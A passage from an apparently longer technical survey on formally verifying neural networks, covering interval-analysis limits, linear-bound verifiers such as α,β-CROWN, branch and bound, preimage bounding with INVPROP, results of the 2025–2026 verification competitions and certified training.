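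The following network comes close, with class 1 when f(x) is above zero:

f(x) = 1 − 10 relu(x − 0.9) − 10 relu(−x − 0.9)

The network f(x) = 1 − 10 ReLU(x − 0.9) − 10 ReLU(−x − 0.9) gives class 1 when f(x) > 0, which happens exactly when x is between −1 and 1. On the box from −0.97 to 0.97, the true minimum of f is 0.3. Interval analysis bounds each ReLU separately, so it subtracts the maximum of both, although no x activates both, and gets a lower bound of 1 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.4. As a result, it can prove class 1 for a box from −a to a only if a is below 0.95. Moving the bends from ±0.9 to ±0.99 and making the slopes ten times as steep raises this limit to 0.995. Repeating the change brings the limit closer to 1, but it never reaches 1.

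The general proof uses the fact that a completely robust network must output 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two such points, there is a box strictly between them for which the forward pass computes an interval that includes that output. Every input in this box gets class 1, but the computed interval includes 0.

This theorem limits only a single forward pass, not VIA or a search that splits boxes. In the example, splitting the input range at 0 proves the rule in two passes, one for x from −0.97 to 0 and one for x from 0 to 0.97. VIA can also prove the rule without splitting. If f(x) is at most 0, the two ReLUs add up to at least 0.1, and since neither exceeds 0.07, each is at least 0.03. Then x must be both at least 0.93 and at most −0.93, which is impossible.

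The limits are stricter for networks with one hidden layer, which Mirman and colleagues call "single-layer". The researchers place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating classes, and require outputs of exactly 1 or −1 at these points. With 2/α + 5 or more points (rounding 2/α up), the forward pass through any such network fails to prove the right class within a distance α of at least one point. Nine points are enough for a distance of 0.5, and 25 for 0.1, even though the points are 2 apart.

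The output has to change direction repeatedly to match the alternating classes. In a network with one hidden layer, a ReLU that turns on as x increases stays on for all larger x. Later units have to cancel its slope, but the forward pass adds up the sizes of all these slopes. Here, another layer can prevent the build-up and make tighter bounds possible by clipping intermediate values. For example, 1 − relu(1 − z) never exceeds 1, however large z is.

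*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives an earlier theorem that relies on clipping. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, some ReLU network approximates the function so well that, for every box of inputs, each end of the forward pass's output interval lies within δ of the corresponding end of the function's true range.

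The proof cuts the function into thin horizontal slices and builds a small network for each. These networks combine bumps, which equal 1 on one part of a grid of inputs and fall to 0 nearby. Clipping keeps each slice's contribution between zero and the slice's height, which is at most δ/2. For any box, only two slices can loosen each of the lower and upper limits, so each limit is off by at most δ.

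The two theorems are compatible because the 2019 theorem allows a small gap, while Mirman and colleagues' theorem rules out a single network without any gap. For the three points, one can apply the 2019 theorem to the function 1 − |x| with δ = 0.01. The function's minimum on a box from −a to a is 1 − a, so the forward pass gives a lower limit of at least 0.99 − a. This proves class 1 for every a below 0.99. A smaller δ brings the limit on a closer to 1, but each choice of δ requires a different network and leaves a gap.

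Baader and colleagues describe the practical meaning of their theorem more strongly, saying that for any satisfactory network, there is an equally accurate one for which intervals can prove as much as an exact method can for the original. The later theorem shows that this can't be true without a tolerance. For rule extraction, a narrow gap near the border matters little, because a finite number of boxes usually leaves a strip undecided there anyway.

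A more serious obstacle is that the theorem supplies a new network, while rule extraction starts from a given one. The bounds depend on how a network computes its function. Baader and colleagues give two ReLU networks that compute the same function, with outputs between 0 and 1. For inputs from 0 to 1, the forward pass gives the correct range for one network and a range of 0 to 1.5 for the other. Similarly, the function above that VIA couldn't handle is always 0.5, so a network with no hidden units and a bias of 0.5 would compute it with exact bounds.

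One could try to replace a network with an equivalent one that has tight bounds. If the two outputs never differ by more than δ, a rule for class 1 carries over to the original network whenever the replacement's output is proven to exceed the threshold by more than δ. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the existence theorem to sigmoid and most other common activation functions, but its results also show why this plan fails in general. Its construction, like that of Baader and colleagues, uses a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With eleven grid points per input, ten inputs give about 26 billion points.

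Wang and colleagues also proved that, under standard assumptions, there is no efficient way to construct the replacement network. If there were, a single forward pass through it would quickly approximate the range of the original network's output. For outputs between 0 and 1, finding the range to within 0.5 is trivial, because 0.5 is always a close enough estimate for both ends. For any smaller tolerance, Wang and colleagues show the problem is harder than the NP-complete problems, assuming NP doesn't contain all of coNP.

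## How much tighter bounding methods achieve

The main weakness of validity-interval analysis (VIA) is that it passes only one interval per unit from layer to layer. Thrun suggested that considering several layers at once could avoid this. Later programs, called neural network verifiers, do so by passing linear expressions instead of intervals. If every unit is linear, as in the earlier rotation example and the example on which VIA stalled, these expressions give exact bounds in a single pass. The bounds still lose precision when a ReLU can be either on or off, and a verifier may have to examine many cases to recover it.

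### Bounding each ReLU between two lines

Suppose the net input z of a ReLU unit lies between l and u. If l is at least zero, the activation h equals z, and if u is at most zero, h is 0. Otherwise the unit is undecided, and h lies between two lines:

αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the function's values at l and u. The lower line can have any slope α from 0 to 1.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, describe how verifiers use such lines to find a lower bound on the output:

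1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations.
2. Replace each activation with its lower line if its weight is positive, and with its upper line if its weight is negative.
3. Write the net inputs in these lines as weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, and combine the terms for each activation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
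5. Set each input to its worst value.

The last step is the worst-case sum for a single-layer network. The method preserves dependencies because opposite effects of the same activation cancel in step 3, before step 5 selects worst-case values.

A small network shows the difference. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and it gives class 1 when y is above zero:

h₁ = relu(x₁)
h₂ = relu(x₁ − x₂)
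y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.7

The difference h₁ − h₂ always equals the smaller of the two inputs, so y is at least 0.7 and every input gets class 1. The interval method gives both hidden units the range 0 to 1, so its lower bound on y is 0 − 1 + 0.7 = −0.3, which is too low to prove that every input gets class 1.

With linear bounds, h₁ is simply x₁, because its net input is never negative. The net input of h₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Substituting both gives

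y ≥ x₁ − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + 0.7 = x₁/2 + x₂/2 + 0.2

This is at least 0.2, which proves the rule. The bound is still 0.5 below the true minimum, because the upper line allows h₂ to be 0.5 when both inputs are 0.

Linear bounds also avoid the limit that Mirman and colleagues proved for interval arithmetic, at least in the earlier example with three points on a line. On the box from −0.97 to 0.97, the upper lines of the two ReLUs slope in opposite directions, so x cancels in their sum. The linear bound then equals the true minimum, 0.3, whereas interval arithmetic gives −0.4.

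The slope α of the lower line can also affect the bound. For x between −1 and 1, the expression 1 + x − relu(x) never exceeds 1. Setting α = 1 gives an upper bound of exactly 1, while α = 0 gives 2. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning program, α,β-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes step by step to tighten the bounds. Every slope from 0 to 1 is valid, so stopping the adjustment early can't lead to a false proof.

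Tighter bounds take more computation in deep networks. The lines require limits l and u for every hidden unit, so the verifier has to repeat the procedure for each layer, going back to the inputs each time. As Salman and colleagues point out, the running time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers. A network with thirty weight layers needs 465 passes through a single layer, compared with 30 for interval arithmetic.

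### Splitting undecided units

If the bias in the small network is 0.3 instead of 0.7, every input still gets class 1, but the linear lower bound falls to −0.2 and the proof fails. A verifier can still prove the rule by considering two cases. If the second unit is off, h₂ is 0 and y equals x₁ + 0.3. If it is on, h₂ equals x₁ − x₂ and y equals x₂ + 0.3. In both cases y is at least 0.3, so the rule is valid.

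A network with k undecided units can have up to 2ᵏ cases, but verifiers usually avoid examining them all by using branch and bound. They split one unit into two cases, compute new bounds for each, and split further only where the proof still fails. Fixing one unit can also tighten the bounds on others enough to decide them. Branch and bound probably can't be fast for every network, because checking rules is coNP-complete.

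Two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how many units are undecided. One of the competition's benchmarks creates harder problems with ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that the outputs stay the same but units that were always on or always off become undecided.

### What better lines alone cannot achieve

Salman and colleagues measured how much verifiers could gain from better bounds without splitting. The lines h = 0, h = z and the upper line form a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. A linear program that uses this triangle for every unit gives the best bound for methods that relax each activation function separately and use only the limits on its net input. Salman and colleagues also proved that the same limit applies to a second family of methods, which maximise a lower bound instead of minimising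 the output directly.

They computed this best bound for networks that recognise handwritten digits and small photographs, using more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows three digit networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each. The second column gives the largest change allowed to each pixel, as a share of the brightness range. The last three columns give the share of test images for which each method couldn't prove that every such change leaves the image correctly classified. The exact search was limited to an hour per problem.

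| Training | Largest change | Errors on unchanged images | Errors found with changes | Unproved: exact search | Unproved: best triangle bound | Unproved: fast linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.33% | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For tight bounds | 0.1 | 4.09% | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

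For the adversarially trained network, the best triangle bound proved about 10 percentage points more images safe than the fast one. It still left 61.59 percent of the images unproved, although at most 34.37 percent can be unsafe. At least 27 percent of the images were therefore safe, but no method of this kind could prove it.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the limit while still treating units one at a time. Its tighter relaxation uses the separate inputs to each unit, not only the range of their weighted sum. In the small network, x₂ can't be negative, so h₂ = relu(x₁ − x₂) can't exceed x₁. With the bias of 0.3, this gives y ≥ x₁ − x₁ + 0.3 = 0.3, which is exact and needs no splitting. The triangle relaxation doesn't give this bound because it uses only the range of x₁ − x₂, from −1 to 1. In tests on standard verification networks, a fast algorithm based on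 the tighter relaxation did better than the best triangle bound.

### Working back from the output

VIA also proves the rule with a bias of 0.3, in its second sweep, although one pass of linear bounds fails. VIA succeeds because it works backward from the opposite of the rule's conclusion. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) added this idea to linear bounds. Its method, INVPROP, starts from a condition on the output and bounds the set of inputs that can satisfy it.

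In the small network, suppose y is at most 0. Then h₂ is at least x₁ + 0.3. Since h₂ is also at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, x₁ + x₂ must be at most 0.4. The net input of h₂ must therefore lie between −0.4 and 0.4 instead of between −1 and 1, which lowers the upper bound on h₂ to (x₁ − x₂ + 0.4)/2. With this new bound, the same calculation shows that x₁ + x₂ must be at most −0.2. This is impossible, so the network assigns no input to class 0.

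INVPROP works in rounds that resemble VIA's sweeps. It begins with bounds from a quick forward calculation, then goes from the last hidden layer back to the inputs, tightening the bounds on each unit. It repeats this backward pass until the bounds stop improving. Unlike VIA, it uses the constraints from all layers each time it bounds a unit. It also improves a formula that gives a valid bound at every step, rather than solving linear programs exactly.

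Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on a small network that controls a moving object with two state variables. They asked which states could lead to a collision with an obstacle ten steps later, which is equivalent to analysing a network with 21 layers. INVPROP's region was 1.46 times as large as the true set, as estimated from a million samples. The region from the best available earlier method was about 4,021 times as large as the true set and took more than twice as long to compute. Repeated tightening reduced the volume of INVPROP's region by four orders of magnitude.

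This region contains every state that leads to the collision, plus some that don't. It therefore gives a valid rule that from any state outside the region, the object doesn't hit the obstacle at that step. The boundary consists of up to 40 straight lines, so the rule is precise but not easy to read. Kotha and colleagues also mention work by Zhang and colleagues that approximates such sets from the inside. This is closer to ordinary rule extraction because every region inside the set gives a valid rule.

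INVPROP's output constraint helped less when the task was only to check small boxes around images. On four digit networks, α,β-CROWN proved 149 of 200 cases without INVPROP and 154 with it. On an object-detection network with 167,000 units, it proved 48 of the 116 harder cases without INVPROP and 54 with it. There, Kotha and colleagues applied the output constraint only to the last two intermediate layers, because refining every layer takes much more computation as depth increases. They expect the method to perform poorly on complicated regions when there are many inputs.

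Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, give up certainty to handle larger problems. They argue that provable methods can't scale well because computing exactly which inputs produce a given output is #P-hard. Their method uses randomised decision trees to propose regions with the desired output, then refines them by sampling more inputs. It guarantees, with high confidence, that the regions contain few wrong inputs and cover most of the right ones. Like the third approach, this verification method fits rules to a network's answers.

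### Explaining one decision with a verifier

A verifier can also find a provable explanation for a single decision, meaning a small set of input values that guarantees the predicted class. The procedure is essentially Craven and Shavlik's 1994 method of dropping one condition at a time, with a modern verifier doing the checks. If a check runs out of time, the procedure keeps that condition, so the explanation is still valid but may contain unnecessary conditions.

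The procedure can be slow because it runs one check per input. An image with 784 pixels could take nearly 22 hours with a limit of 100 seconds per check. The checks also tend to get harder as the procedure goes on, because each freed pixel widens the box and can leave more ReLUs undecided. Letting the free pixels change only slightly makes the checks easier, but the explanation then covers only images close to the original.

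### What current verifiers can prove

The annual verification competition gives the best overall picture of what these programs can do. Its problems have the same logical form as extracted rules: the task is to determine whether the network's output meets a condition for every input in a given region. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

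The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six of these sets. The time limits are averages per problem.

| Task of the network | Inputs | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 5 | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Certifying that a controller is safe | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | about 90 s | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 348 s | 45 | 17 | 0 |
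| Generating road images | 5 | 500,000–68 million | 17 min | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Classifying images with 7 × 250 units | 784 or 3,072 | 575,000–1.1 million | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Classifying images into 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |

A problem's difficulty depends on more than the network's number of parameters. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters, but α,β-CROWN settled 20 of 21 problems about them, partly because only five inputs vary, each over a small range. In some of the problems about aircraft parts, only 2 to 16 of the several hundred inputs vary. The problems about safe controllers are closest to broad rules, because each covers the controller's entire range of states, but they have at most six inputs.

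Verifiers have improved a lot on the collision-avoidance networks, each of which has 300 hidden units in six layers. When researchers first checked properties of these networks, individual runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 checks within the time limit of about two minutes.

The same networks allow a rough comparison of methods. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that uses linear bounds without splitting, proved 54 of the 139 valid properties. Agate, an early version of a program that uses interval arithmetic and splits the input box, proved 85. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting, proved all 139. For the networks that predict the life of aircraft parts, Agate proved none of the 45 valid properties. This fits the earlier finding that splitting input boxes can make up for loose intervals only if there are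 few inputs.

The overall score of 94 percent comes from problems that researchers proposed and the competing teams voted into the main track, so it doesn't estimate how often a verifier could prove a randomly chosen rule. Some problem sets leave out easy cases. For the 100-class networks, the designers removed images that a simple linear bound could handle. Most image problems also concern tiny changes to one picture, whereas a short rule leaves many inputs unconstrained.

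Verifiers can also make mistakes. The organisers recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with none. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so an output very close to the threshold can end up on the other side. Ladner and colleagues hope future competitions will require verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check.

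### Training a network to be easier to verify

Salman and colleagues' results show how strongly training affects verification. For the network trained for tight bounds, even the fast linear bound came close to the exact answer, and the exact search finished every problem within its time limit. Neither was true of the adversarially trained network, which has the same layout.

Training for tight bounds reduces accuracy more when it allows for larger changes. Allowing for changes of up to 0.1 doubled the digit network's errors on unchanged images, compared with ordinary training. The error rate rose to 15.72 percent for changes of up to 0.2 and 39.22 percent for 0.3.

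Newer training methods lose less accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for seven-layer networks that classify small photographs. Training for changes of 2/255 gave 83.54 percent accuracy, compared with 63.0 percent for the interval-trained network that Mao and colleagues tested. For changes of 8/255, the accuracies were 57.19 and 42.2 percent. The networks differ in design, so training may not explain the whole improvement.

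| Photographs and largest change | Network | Accuracy | Correct and proved safe | Checks that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 10 classes, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 10 classes, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 10 classes, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| 200 classes, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
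| 200 classes, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each check. For changes of 2/255, it proved fewer answers safe for the wide network than for the standard one, although the wide network was more accurate. The wide network isn't necessarily less robust, because if all the unfinished checks had succeeded, 74.6 percent of its answers would count as safe, compared with 72.6 percent for the standard network. The verifier's speed therefore limits what researchers can learn even about networks trained to be easy to verify.

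Such training makes bounds tight for small changes around training examples, but the bounds may not stay tight over the much larger box that a short rule covers.

### Verified networks and large current models

The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, nearly 1,300 times as many, and some later models have more than a trillion. The gap can be far wider for transformers, the type of network these language models use. One set of problems uses two image transformers with two or three layers and only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Its designers kept them small because transformers are so difficult to verify.

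One set of problems does involve language, but the proofs cover only a small classifier, not the language model that supplies its inputs. The language model converts each sentence into numbers, and the classifier, which has 30 inputs and 128 hidden units, decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The designers rephrase a sentence in several ways and draw the smallest box around the resulting points, and a verifier can prove that the classifier gives the right answer throughout that box. However, the language model could place a new rephrasing outside the box, and the rule's conditions are limits on 30 numbers that have no obvious meaning to a reader.
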